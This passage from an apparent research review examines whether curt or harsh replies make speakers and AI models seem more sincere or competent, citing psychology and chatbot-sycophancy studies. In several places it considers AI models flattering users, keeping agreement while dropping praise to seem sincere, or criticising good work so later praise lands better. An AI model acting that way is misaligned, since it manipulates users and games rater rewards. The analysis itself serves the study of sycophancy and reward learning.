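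The regression from the first of these experiments implies that someone with the lowest possible prejudice score would find the insults about 1.3 points less authentic when the rules forbade them. Only people who scored above about 4.7 out of 7 for prejudice would find them more authentic. Attribution theory wouldn't predict this, because it suggests that breaking a rule should make a remark seem more heartfelt to everyone. Defying a rule seems to make a speaker come across as more authentic to people who dislike the rule and less authentic to people who accept it.

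White and Crandall describe a 2017 paper on political candidates by Pillow and colleagues, who found that candid speech made a candidate seem authentic to people who liked the candidate, and less so to people who didn't. Candidates who seemed unfiltered also seemed to reject outside influence, which made them seem authentic.

In *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018) studied a more extreme case, a candidate who tells obvious lies, in two online experiments about an imaginary college election. According to their abstract (reproduced in Bownds, 2018, *Authentic lies*), such a candidate can seem authentic when one side of a social divide sees the political system as flawed or illegitimate. Supporting opposite sides doesn't by itself explain why people see him so differently. Zuckerman Sivan told MIT Sloan, his business school, that the candidate's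 supporters hear the lie as an attack on the establishment. If he is right, people can find a speaker authentic without believing what he says.

### A rude politician who seemed less sincere

Vargiu and Nai (2022), in *Sincerity Over Accuracy*, asked about sincerity more directly and found the opposite of what they expected. They first asked 424 Americans whether they supported supervised injection sites, where people can take illegal drugs with medical staff nearby. Each participant then read a made-up news article in which a British council candidate argued against the participant's view.

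In half of the articles, the candidate was uncivil and simplistic. He said his opponent and his friends "must be nuts" and argued in slogans. In the other half, he acknowledged that people disagreed and gave fuller arguments that cited research. Participants then rated whether he was sincere about his emotions or putting on an act.

In Vargiu and Nai's study, the rude candidate scored 0.38 points lower on the seven-point sincerity scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. He was also slightly less persuasive, although that difference was borderline. Vargiu and Nai had predicted that he would seem more sincere and so be more persuasive. People who value sincerity above accuracy reacted much like everyone else, although the researchers had expected rudeness to work especially well on them.

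A further analysis suggested that how reasonable the argument seemed mattered more to readers than sincerity. Readers also rated the rude candidate's argument as less reasonable, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale, and this accounted for nearly all of the style's indirect effect on persuasion. Liberals marked him down for it more than conservatives did.

The rude candidate in this experiment was also the simplistic one, so we can't tell which quality made him seem insincere. Every participant read an argument against their own view, and nobody knew the candidate's party, so a rude ally might have done better. The main analysis also left out 44 people whose opinions had hardened after they read the article, and some of them may have been the most annoyed by it.

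Different questions are a more likely reason than disagreement alone for the gap between these results and those in *Tell It Like It Is*, where even readers who disagreed found the offensive senator harder to influence. A politician who calls his opponents nuts may seem unlikely to change his mind and also seem to be performing for the cameras.

### Dominant, cold or just blunt?

A flat contradiction can make a speaker seem powerful, whether or not it makes him seem sincere. De Araujo, Altay and colleagues (2022), in *Dominant Jerks*, tested this in two experiments with 635 people in Britain. In the first, participants read about four colleagues chatting over coffee. In two versions of the story, one colleague says Messi is the best footballer ever, two others agree, and then Allan says that in fact it's Ronaldo. His colleagues nod in one version and shake their heads in the other. In the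 third version, Allan agrees with them about Messi.

| Average rating of Allan, from 1 to 7 | Agrees with colleagues | Contradicts them, and they shake their heads | Contradicts them, and they nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dominance** | 3.26 | 4.47 | 5.03 |
| **Competence** | 3.88 | 4.42 | 4.38 |
| **Warmth** | 4.39 | 3.97 | 3.78 |

Allan isn't especially rude here, so these results are mainly about disagreement. Disagreeing made him seem more dominant and competent but colder. When his colleagues gave way, he seemed most dominant, and participants thought he was more likely to be the colleagues' boss.

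The second experiment replaced football with offensive statements. Allan again seemed most dominant when he challenged his colleagues and they accepted it. But he now seemed cold in every version, apparently because the offensive statements alone were enough to make him seem so. His warmth rating was 2.63 when his colleagues already agreed with him and 2.67 when they gave way. Contradicting them also no longer reliably made him seem more competent.

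De Araujo and colleagues didn't ask whether Allan was sincere, but their results suggest another reason a rater might pick the curt criticism of the soup plan. "This doesn't work" may sound like it comes from an expert or a boss, and the rater may defer to it without considering whether the assistant means it.

Whether people notice the bluntness or the hostility may also depend on where they come from. Günsoy, Olcaysoy Okten and Demaske (2024), in *Rude or just blunt?*, ran four studies with 1,126 people on the traits people spontaneously infer from potentially offensive behaviour. They compared Americans from "honour cultures", such as the South, where people are more likely to retaliate against insults to their reputation, with Americans from "dignity cultures", such as the North. In the first two studies, people from honour cultures inferred both hostile and non-hostile traits, while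 people from dignity cultures inferred only hostile ones.

Southern raters might therefore be more likely to see a curt assistant as merely blunt, but not necessarily more forgiving. People from honour cultures were more inclined to confront someone when they inferred hostility, while people from dignity cultures were not. In *Who are you calling rude?*, people from a high-honour culture marked someone who broke a social norm down more for morality than for competence, compared with people from a low-honour culture. Honesty is a moral trait, so this finding is a bad sign for an assistant whose rudeness is meant to make it seem honest.

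### Swearing

At first, swearing looks like the form of harshness most likely to make a speaker seem sincere. In *Appearing credible? Swearing helps!* (2005), the Dutch psychologists Rassin and van der Heijden gave people fictional testimony with or without swear words, and the participants found it more believable with swearing. A victim or suspect who swears may seem too upset to choose their words, which would fit the idea that people trust speech that doesn't look strategic.

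We shouldn't expect swearing to make speakers seem more credible in every setting. In 2006, Cory Scherer and Brad Sagarin had students listen to a speech in favour of lower tuition fees, with the word "damn" at the beginning, at the end or not at all. The swearing made the speech more persuasive and the speaker seem more intense, but did not affect his credibility. The students probably supported lower fees already. Users would probably also have less reason to take an assistant's swearing as a loss of composure, since it has not been through something upsetting such as a robbery.

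A better-known paper, *Frankly, We Do Give a Damn* (2017), instead tested whether people who swear really are more honest. Gilad Feldman and colleagues reported that they are, based on a questionnaire with 276 people, the language of more than 73,000 Facebook users, and a comparison of American states. The questionnaire measured dishonesty with a "lie scale", which asks people whether they have virtues that hardly anyone has, such as always keeping their promises. People who claimed more of these virtues counted as less honest, and they also swore less.

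Reinout de Vries and colleagues objected in 2018 that this gets the scale backwards. In an anonymous survey, where nobody gains anything by lying, people who say they always keep their promises may be more reliable than average. They found that people who scored higher on a standard personality measure of honesty and humility swore less.

The critics have a good point about the lie scale, but neither side's answer would show what raters believe, because people could trust or distrust swearing whether or not it is a good guide to honesty.

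### Anger

People clearly misjudge anger in someone accused of wrongdoing. In *Anger Damns the Innocent* (2021), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that people treated an angry denial as a sign of guilt, which meant they didn't believe it. They found this across several studies with almost 5,000 online participants, and with 136 professionals such as fraud investigators and auditors.

The researchers then studied how people react to accusations and found that the falsely accused were angrier than the rightly accused. Anger was therefore a sign of innocence, but the observers had taken it as a sign of guilt. People also thought that silent suspects were at least as guilty as angry ones.

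Accusations are a special case, because both guilty and innocent people have a reason to look offended. Anger about an injustice to somebody else might come across differently. But users often tell an assistant that it has made a mistake, which is something like an accusation. If people react as they did in these studies, an assistant that responds irritably would seem less believable, even if its original answer was right.

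### What would carry over to a curt assistant?

The best evidence is for offensive labels for social groups, which reliably strengthen the impression that nobody tells the speaker what to say. AI companies are unlikely to let an assistant use such labels, and none of these experiments varied the tone of a milder sentence, such as "This doesn't work", while keeping its content fixed. Curtness may have a weaker version of the same effect, since it can also seem uncalculated. The evidence gives weaker support to the idea that curtness would make an assistant seem more sincere.

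The effect would depend heavily on who is judging. Most of these speakers were rude about someone other than the person judging them. The closest match to the author of the $9 soup plan is a conservative who hears a senator insult a group that conservatives care about. In that case, the senator seemed less warm and almost no more authentic. A user who already thinks a business partner's plan is hopeless is more like someone who hears a politician say what they have long wanted to say, and agreement would explain much of that user's praise for the assistant's honesty.

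People who see a harsh speaker as independent may still not choose him for a job that requires independence. At the end of the fifth experiment in *Tell It Like It Is*, participants compared two senators who held the same position, one politically correct and the other not, and chose one to defend it against the leaders of their own party. Participants had rated the politically incorrect senator as harder to influence, but only 20% chose him. Among those who agreed with his position, only 23% did.

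## What do likability, warmth and small failures do to perceived honesty?

Rudeness makes a speaker less likeable, and people may be slower to believe someone they dislike. The halo effect is the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one way is good in others. If this effect extends to honesty, the warm criticism of the soup plan should seem more sincere than the curt one, even though both point out the same loss.

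### Do likeable people seem more authentic?

Rivera, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Liking Predicts Judgments of Authenticity in Real-Time Interactions*, tested this in three studies with a total of 622 people, who met in small groups. They compared liking with two other things that might make a person seem authentic: the person's mood and how they behaved at the time. They measured behavior on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and extraversion.

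In the first study, the group's liking for a person predicted how authentic they found that person, but the person's own descriptions of their mood and behaviour didn't. This comparison slightly favours liking, because the same observers rated both liking and authenticity, and some observers give everyone high marks. In the second study, observers rated mood and behaviour too. Both now predicted perceived authenticity, but liking was still the stronger predictor. The third study varied how likeable a person was and found that likeable people seemed more authentic, so liking someone can cause us to see them as genuine.

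*On Liking and Perceived Authenticity* (Garcia, 2019) is an undergraduate thesis from the laboratory of one of Rivera's co-authors. In the study, 66 students at Texas A&M University told small groups about their most embarrassing moments and favourite memories, then rated one another. The table shows how closely some of these ratings correlated with perceived authenticity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

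| Impression of another group member | Correlation with perceived authenticity |
|---|---|
| **Likeable** | 0.59 |
| **Agreeable** | 0.50 |
| **Conscientious** | 0.46 |
| **Powerful** | 0.38 |
| **In a bad mood** | −0.31 |

In Garcia's study, students rated agreeable people as more authentic, with a correlation of 0.50. Much of this comes from liking, since students also liked agreeable people. Garcia's data imply that the correlation would fall to about 0.23 among people whom the raters liked equally. The average agreeableness rating was 5.70 out of 7, so hardly anyone in these groups can have been rude, and the study compares very pleasant students with fairly pleasant ones.

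One explanation for the link is that people expect the "true self" to be good. Sedikides and Schlegel (2024), in *Distilling the concept of authenticity*, review evidence that people in many cultures believe this about themselves and others. People with this belief would see kindness as part of someone's real character and nastiness as a lapse. In experiments described in Neuroscience News' *How Can We Know Other People's "True Selves"?*, participants who read short descriptions of people felt they knew most about the true selves of those described as moral. Attribution theory predicts something closer to the opposite, that behaviour society disapproves of reveals the most about a person.

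Seeming authentic can also lead to being liked. In *Just be real with me*, Rossignac-Milon, Pillemer and colleagues (2024) followed people who met at professional networking events, and found that those who had seemed authentic were more likely to have formed a relationship with the other person four weeks later. Their theory is that people signal authenticity partly by being open and vulnerable, and partly by being spontaneous and breaking with convention, which suggests that they aren't just doing what the situation demands. A curt assistant might therefore seem authentic, because it breaks the convention that assistants are polite. However, they also found that authenticity led to relationships through "shared reality", the feeling that two people see the world in the same way, and that feeling may be hard to create when an assistant has just rejected someone's business plan.

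### Friendliness and trust

Friendly people also seem more believable when others are judging whether they are lying. In 2011, Timothy Levine and colleagues studied why viewers believe some people more than others, regardless of whether they are telling the truth, using videotaped interviews in which students said whether they had cheated in a trivia game. An honest-seeming "demeanour" had eleven features, including a pleasant and friendly manner, confidence and a lack of hesitation. Viewers judged honesty much better than chance when demeanour matched the facts, and worse than chance when honest people seemed dishonest and liars seemed honest.

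Levine's team treated the eleven features as a group, so their results don't show how much friendliness contributes by itself. A curt reply such as "This doesn't work" might do badly on friendliness but well on confidence, because it contains no hesitation.

Politeness can make people seem more authentic even when they are asking for money, which gives listeners a reason to suspect ingratiation. PsyPost's *Verbal cues of authenticity are linked to positive social and business outcomes* (2022) describes research by David Markowitz and colleagues that included an analysis of entrepreneurs' pitches to investors. Entrepreneurs who used polite and complimentary language tended to seem more authentic, while those who used a lot of financial terms or talked themselves up seemed less so. But the researchers' example of complimentary language was "thank you", which is much milder than praise like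 "What a great idea!", and polite entrepreneurs may also differ from the others in other ways.

Agreeable people also earn more trust in a broader sense. In *The Effects of Partner Extraversion and Agreeableness on Trust*, Stavrova and colleagues (2022) told participants about a partner's personality and asked them to decide whether to trust that partner. Agreeableness multiplied the odds of trusting by 2.89 even after the researchers controlled for how likeable the partner seemed, so liking can't be the whole reason. This kind of trust concerns whether a partner will treat us well, so we could trust an agreeable friend with our money and still doubt his praise for our cooking.

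People often find it hard to separate judgements of likability and trustworthiness. *Economic Profits Enhance Trust, Perceived Integrity and Memory of Fairness* reports an experiment in which 52 people rated photographs of their partners in an economic game, and their ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.77. When two ratings correlate that strongly, a researcher who measures only one can easily mistake it for the other.

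Being less likable doesn't always make someone seem less authentic. *Effects of regulating emotional expression on authenticity* reports an experiment in which some people hid their emotions during a conversation. They felt less authentic than the others did, and their partners liked them less but didn't find them any less authentic. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a core feature of authenticity* (2022), "realness", as measured by a questionnaire, was related to likability and agreeableness but distinct from both. A cold assistant could therefore be unpopular without seeming fake. It would then avoid the penalty that Rivera and colleagues lead us to expect, but it would have no advantage over a warm one.

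### Can people tell who is authentic?

If people were good at spotting authenticity, it would matter less that liking sways them. They think they are good at it. In *Are You for Real?*, Bailey and Levy (2022) asked 140 people online and 229 business students whether they could tell when others were being genuine or fake, and the average answers were 5.16 and 5.44 out of 7.

They then tested this in two classes of business students, 778 people whom the school had randomly assigned to small teams. The students rated their own authenticity, including whether they were more sincere than strategic with people. Some weeks later, their classmates rated them on the same statements, which gave 4,040 pairs of ratings.

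Students' self-ratings and their classmates' ratings of them were almost unrelated. In the first class, students who rated themselves one standard deviation higher were rated only 0.04 standard deviations higher by classmates. In the second class the difference was 0.01, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The students weren't bad judges of character in general, since the equivalent figure for extraversion in the first class was 0.46.

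Bailey and Levy also worked out where the differences between ratings came from. In the first class, 41% of the variation came from the raters, some of whom found everyone more authentic than others did. Another 45% came from the particular pairing of rater and student. Only 6% came from the student being rated, and in the second class only 4% did. Students who thought of themselves as authentic tended to see authenticity in others, and students overestimated their classmates' authenticity more when they knew them well.

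Disagreeable students did not seem more authentic than agreeable ones. The personality questionnaire measured agreeableness by asking people whether they were "sympathetic, warm" or "critical, quarrelsome". In the first class, agreeableness made no significant difference to how authentic students seemed. In the second, agreeable students seemed slightly more authentic, by 0.04 standard deviations.

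Raters may disagree just as much about which reply sounds sincere, in which case a reward model would mainly learn whatever small bias they share. The shared part could be larger than 6%, though, because a warm reply and a curt one probably differ more than two business students who are both trying to make a good impression.

### Why another researcher found accuracy

In *Can We Discern Authenticity in Others?*, a dissertation at the University of California, Berkeley, Castro (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In the first three studies, each member of a romantic couple reported how authentic they had felt in a particular situation and how authentic they thought their partner had felt.

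| Situation | Link between what one partner felt and what the other perceived |
|---|---|
| **Making a sacrifice for the relationship** | 0.19 |
| **Discussing a change one of them wanted** | 0.38 |
| **Discussing one partner's personal distress** | 0.46 |
| **Discussing a conflict between them** | −0.06 |

The first three figures are statistically significant. During conflicts, people had no idea how authentic their partners felt.

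Castro then showed 20-second clips of the conflicts to students who didn't know the couples, and the students could see a difference in authenticity that the couples had missed. The clips showed six people who had rated their own authenticity between 1 and 3 out of 5, and six who had rated it 4 or 5. In the first of these studies, 133 students rated the lower group 3.04 on average and the higher group 3.73. In a repeat with 324 students, the averages were 2.94 and 3.71.

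The most obvious reason the business students failed where strangers succeeded in under a minute is that they answered a different question. Bailey and Levy asked mainly what kind of person somebody was, while Castro asked how somebody felt in one conversation. A person who feels false during an argument may fidget or look away, but general authenticity has no outward sign like that. Bailey and Levy also found no link between classmates' ratings and whether students felt they were pretending, but that question covered the whole course rather than one conversation.

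Castro also made the task easier by choosing equal numbers of people who had felt very authentic and people who hadn't. A random selection would have included few who hadn't, because most people in the original study had.

The more serious problem is that the students judged only 12 people. Perhaps the six who felt inauthentic also happened to be quiet, or to look uncomfortable on camera. Hundreds of students watching the same clips would all pick up the same difference, and repeating the study with those clips wouldn't remove it. Castro's statistics allowed for differences between students but not for the chance that a different 12 people would have been harder to read. Her results are good evidence that students could judge these 12, but weaker evidence that people can judge strangers in general. Bailey and Levy studied far more people and didn't select them for being easy to tell apart,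 so their result is the safer guide to everyday judgements.

Even so, Castro suggests that the couples in conflict failed because people who are busy defending themselves have less attention to spare for what their partner feels. A user whose plan the assistant has just criticised is in a somewhat similar position, while a contractor rating the exchange is more like the students watching the clips. But the contractor has much less to go on than the students did, because a written reply has no face or voice.

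### The pratfall effect

Small failures sometimes make an impressive speaker more likeable, and if liking makes people seem more genuine, such failures could make the speaker seem more genuine too. In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*, Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) played 48 male students at the University of Minnesota one of four versions of a tape of someone supposedly trying out for a quiz team. In two versions he answered 92% of the difficult questions correctly and mentioned that he was an honours student and edited the yearbook. In the other two he answered 30% correctly and had a mediocre record. One version of each pair ended with a clatter as he spilled coffee over his new suit.

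The students then said how much they liked him. The table shows their average scores, where higher numbers mean more liking.

| | No accident | Spills coffee |
|---|---|---|
| **Outstanding contestant** | 20.8 | 30.2 |
| **Average contestant** | 17.8 | −2.5 |

The coffee spill made the outstanding contestant more popular and the average one much less so. Aronson and colleagues suggested that very able people can seem remote, and that a blunder makes them seem more human. On this explanation, the average contestant already seemed human, so the spill only made him look worse.

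Later experiments showed that the effect depends on who is watching. In 1970, Robert Helmreich, Elliot Aronson and James LeFan found it only among men with average self-esteem. Men with high or low self-esteem preferred the competent person when he didn't blunder. Two years later, Kay Deaux found that women also preferred competent people who didn't blunder. The kind of blunder may matter too. Jones (1987), in *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, complained that few researchers had tested this, and proposed separating blunders that involve the skill on display from those that don't, such as a quiz contestant spilling coffee.

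The contestant in this experiment spilled coffee on himself, which hurt nobody else and may have made people feel sorry for him. He wasn't prickly, so the experiment doesn't show that people warm to flawed and prickly assistants. The students said how much they liked him, but nobody asked them whether he was honest.

Aronson and colleagues found that a blunder makes a competent person more likeable, and Rivera and colleagues found that likeable people seem authentic. A blunder might therefore make a competent person seem more sincere, but no experiment here tested both steps together. The argument doesn't apply to rudeness, because rudeness makes people less likeable.

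For an assistant, the closest equivalent to spilling coffee might be a harmless typo in an otherwise excellent answer. A mistake in the soup arithmetic, by contrast, would be a failure at the task itself. Neither error should help an assistant that users already consider mediocre.

### Is honesty a kind of warmth?

So far warmth and honesty have mostly gone together, and one influential theory treats them as nearly the same. In 2002, Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed that stereotypes of social groups vary mainly in warmth and competence. We see a group as warm if we don't think it competes with us, and as competent if it has high status. Americans in their studies tended to see elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold.

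Fiske's team measured warmth with traits such as "sincere", tolerant and good-natured, and competence with traits such as "independent". A blunt speaker who seems independent therefore rates higher on competence, but may rate lower on warmth and sincerity. This could explain why politically incorrect senators seemed harder to influence without seeming warmer or more sincere.

Other psychologists think we should split warmth into two qualities, morality (being honest, sincere and trustworthy) and sociability (being likeable, warm and friendly). Colin Wayne Leach, Naomi Ellemers and Manuela Barreto made this distinction in 2007 when they studied how people judge their own social groups. They found that morality mattered more than sociability or competence to whether people thought well of their group. Geoffrey Goodwin, Jared Piazza and Paul Rozin extended the idea to individuals in 2014. They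 found that some traits, such as being principled, are closely tied to morality but only loosely to warmth, while the reverse is true of being easy-going. Moral character predicted people's overall impressions of others better than warmth did, even in obituaries. Silver and colleagues therefore describe a model of morality, sociability and competence as more accurate than one of warmth and competence.

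This separation allows for an honest grump, someone low in sociability and high in morality. The idea that harshness makes people seem honest requires that combination to be possible, but it also requires low sociability to raise perceived morality. That is a much stronger claim, and the three-part model gives no reason to expect it. Rivera and colleagues, and also Garcia, found that people judged likeable others to be more genuine, so the two qualities seem to be correlated in practice even if they differ in principle.

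### When coldness makes people look clever

People sometimes assume that warmth and competence trade off. In 2005, Charles Judd and colleagues described two invented groups to participants. When one group behaved more competently, participants assumed it was also less warm, although the descriptions gave them no reason to. They likewise assumed that a warmer group was less competent. Psychologists call this the compensation effect. It tends to appear when people compare two groups or two individuals. Someone judged alone is more likely to benefit from a halo effect, in which one good trait makes people assume others.

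Preference training relies on comparisons. A user who sees only the warm criticism of the soup plan may decide that the assistant is both pleasant and sharp. A rater who sees it next to the curt criticism may start to think of the warm reply as the nice one and the curt reply as the clever one. Judd's team studied people, so this is a guess about raters, but users' reactions to single answers may not match raters' choices between paired answers.

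Teresa Amabile's "Brilliant but cruel", published in 1983, comes closest to a test with written criticism. Students read edited excerpts from real book reviews and thought the unfavourable reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert than the favourable ones, but less likeable. This held even when other readers had judged the favourable review to be better and more forceful, so the quality of the criticism can't have been the reason.

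People may well think that finding fault with a book takes knowledge that praising it doesn't. But people who read a review without having read the book can't tell whether the fault is real. Likewise, a rater who doesn't check the soup arithmetic may credit the critical reply with an insight it doesn't contain.

Some people seem to know that criticism has this effect. Bryan Gibson and Elizabeth Oberlander reported in 2008 that people could be "hypercritical" on purpose, judging others' work more harshly when they wanted to look smart, which is a form of performative disagreement.

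Anger may bring a similar benefit. In experiments published in 2001, Larissa Tiedens found that people thought those who expressed anger deserved more status than those who expressed sadness, partly because angry people seemed more competent. The comparison may exaggerate anger's benefit, since sad people can look weak.

Amabile's readers judged reviews of somebody else's book. A novelist might find a negative review of her own book less clever, so we should expect the effect to be stronger among raters who judge criticism of someone else's plan than among users who wrote the plan themselves. Amabile varied the content of the reviews, making them favorable or unfavorable, but didn't compare a gentle negative review with a harsh one. We therefore can't say whether the warm criticism of the soup plan would look less clever than the curt one.

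### Criticism first, praise later

Critics can regain some of the liking they lose by criticising. In a 1965 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder, 80 women at the University of Minnesota each had seven short conversations with another woman, who was secretly working for the researchers. After each conversation, the participant overheard the woman's opinion of her. These opinions stayed favourable, stayed unfavourable, or changed from one to the other. At the end, participants rated how much they liked the woman on a scale from −10 to 10.

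| What the participant overheard | Average liking |
|---|---|
| **Unfavourable, then favourable** | 7.67 |
| **Favourable throughout** | 6.42 |
| **Unfavourable throughout** | 2.52 |
| **Favourable, then unfavourable** | 0.87 |

Participants liked the woman most when she started out critical and changed her mind. Her early criticism may have shown that she had standards, so that her later praise meant something. Or the criticism may have made participants anxious, and the later praise relieved them. The finding concerns liking rather than honesty, and later attempts to repeat it had mixed results.

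An assistant that criticised a user's first draft and praised the second might benefit in the same way. That would be fine if the second draft really was better, but an assistant could also criticise a good first draft to make its later praise more welcome.

Ordinary preference training is unlikely to teach a model to criticize first and praise later. When raters choose between two replies at each turn, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, their pleasure at the praise counts toward the reply that contains it. They have already judged the criticism, several turns earlier, when it was simply unwelcome. A developer who collected a single rating for a whole conversation would be more likely to reward the sequence.

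### Does harshness buy competence or honesty?

The evidence that disagreeableness makes people seem competent is better than the evidence that it makes them seem honest, although it has gaps. The critics in Amabile's study seemed cleverer, and so did the man who contradicted his colleagues about football. Offensive language didn't have the same effect, and the senator who said "illegals" seemed about as competent as the one who didn't. Criticism or contradiction, and perhaps the confidence behind it, therefore seems to make people look clever more than unpleasant wording does.

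There is much less evidence that harshness makes people seem honest than that it makes them seem competent. Amabile's study was about intelligence and liking, so her critics may have seemed honest too. Where researchers measured something close to honesty, the results mostly point the other way: likeable people seemed more authentic, friendliness was part of an honest-seeming demeanour, and a politician who was both rude and simplistic seemed less sincere. None of these experiments had the same people rate both competence and honesty for warm and curt versions of one criticism. It's therefore reasonable to believe, though not certain, that harshness raises perceived competence more than perceived honesty.

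Whether raters prefer a reply because it sounds expert or because it sounds honest may not matter much for preference training, since their votes count the same either way. A developer who asked raters only whether harsh replies seemed more honest could be reassured when they said no, and still be training the assistant to find fault with good plans.

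## How do people judge an AI system that disagrees with them?

Several research groups have tested how people react when a real chatbot disagrees with them. In most of their experiments, people liked and trusted the chatbot less when it disagreed, even if it was polite. They might have taken its disagreement at face value, because a chatbot, unlike the politicians, classmates and book reviewers in the earlier studies, is something many people expect to be neutral, and it has no votes to win.

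### Disagreement looks like bias

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the set-up in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans briefly discussed gun control with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate each participant's views and another to question them and suggest other perspectives. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with a newer model, GPT-5, and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

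Rathje and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one they called "disagreeable", which they had told to challenge people's beliefs but had not told to be rude. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and chose to interact with it. They also saw it as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. The researchers had given both a slant, so participants noticed bias only when it went against their own views, as naive realism would predict. Participants may still have thought the disagreeable chatbot meant what it said.

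*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the chatbot people thought was biased still made their attitudes 2.28 percentage points less extreme than the control group's. The sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and made people 4.04 points more certain of them.

The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy has these effects. Some versions of the chatbot gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, but validation made them enjoy the conversation. Raters who pick the reply they enjoyed more would therefore mostly reward validation.

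### Truthful, genuine and on your side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to measuring sincerity, in three experiments with 2,405 people. They measured "performance trust", which is belief in a chatbot's ability, and "moral trust", which is belief in its integrity. Their 2025 preprint of the same title lists the six ratings that make up the moral trust score. These include whether the chatbot is truthful and genuine, which are close to perceived sincerity, but also whether it is considerate and has goodwill, so a chatbot that seemed honest but cold would score lower.

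In the first two experiments, participants imagined being someone who had asked Reddit, a discussion site, whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Reddit's users had decided that they were. Participants then read a reply that either defended the person or agreed with Reddit's users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

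The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic reply or chatbot than the disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, human or AI adviser (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality of the response** | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| **Performance trust** | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
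| **Moral trust** | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| **Likelihood of using it again** | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

People also gave the sycophantic chatbot more credit for integrity. We might expect the opposite if they took disagreement as a sign of honesty. Some described it in their own words as objective, fair or honest. In the preprint, 7% of the written comments about the sycophantic chatbot mentioned objectivity, compared with 8% for the disapproving one, and the difference wasn't significant.

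In the imagined conflicts, the AI's disapproval was warranted, at least by Reddit's standards, though participants didn't know Reddit's verdict. In the live chats it often wasn't warranted, because the researchers had told the chatbot to condemn whatever the user had done. Participants marked the AI down in both cases, so people seem to penalize even warranted disagreement when they can't tell that it's warranted.

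These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from people rewarding agreement and how much from punishing disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. When an assistant doesn't take a side in an argument, then, the user may assume it agrees with them.

The second experiment also gives a reason to be careful about applying research on human critics to chatbots. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its moral trustworthiness 1.09 points higher than those who believed an AI system had written it, a larger difference than the one between agreement and disapproval.

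### Praise makes agreement suspicious

Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement in the first of these experiments. Each reply came in two versions with the same content, one neutral and one that sounded like a close friend. Tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to apologise, but the friendly tone reduced the sycophantic reply's advantage in moral trust by 0.57 points.

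The 0.61 in the table appears to be the advantage for neutral replies. If so, the advantage for friendly replies was only 0.61 − 0.57, or 0.04 points, and people would then have trusted a friend-like reply about equally whether it defended them or told them that they were wrong. The estimate of the 0.57-point reduction is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −1.14 to almost zero. The preprint reports a slightly larger reduction and also suggests that the friendly tone raised moral trust in the disapproving reply by about 0.41 points.

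Yuan Sun and Ting Wang found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. Their 224 participants discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which either adapted to their opinion or kept giving both sides, and either complimented them or didn't. The table shows how authentic participants found the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Adapts to the user's opinion | Gives both sides throughout |
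|---|---|---|
| **Complimentary** | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| **Neutral** | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot was full of praise, people found it more authentic if it didn't adapt to their opinion, but without the praise they found it more authentic if it did. This reversal is statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Going by the standard errors, neither difference would be significant on its own. The paper also gives an overall average of 4.25, which is higher than the averages for all four conditions, so it's best not to read much into the exact values.

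Participants' comments help to explain the pattern. Twenty-six people whose chatbot complimented them and adapted to their views were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a man whose chatbot agreed with him without praising him thought it did so because he was "making good points", not because it was programmed to agree.

For the soup plan, this suggests that "What a great idea!" would arouse more suspicion than "The numbers are fine. Launch it." Both replies are wrong about the $9 plan. If raters reward replies that seem sincere, a model could get much of that reward by dropping the compliments and continuing to agree. Such a model might also do more harm than an obvious flatterer. Sun and Wang found in a further analysis that the neutral, adapting chatbot was the most likely to leave people's opinions at least as strong as before, but they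 caution that opinions didn't change significantly overall.

The study measured authenticity by asking people whether the chatbot seemed artificial, seemed insincere or was pretending to please its users, and then reversing the scores. A high score therefore means that people didn't suspect the chatbot of faking, which is weaker than believing it was honest. A rude chatbot might score well simply because nobody would accuse it of trying to please.

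Sun and Wang chose not to test a hostile chatbot because, they reasoned, hostility is a different subject from sycophancy and companies train commercial chatbots to avoid it. The two tones they did test differed only slightly. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81, so many may have found both quite friendly. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the effect of removing praise but very little about the effect of adding rudeness.

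Giving both sides of an argument is also milder than telling users they are wrong, but the chatbot that gave both sides still irritated participants more than the one that adapted to them (2.75 against 2.09 on a measure of reactance). The chatbot's tone made no significant difference.

### Accurate, respectful and less trusted

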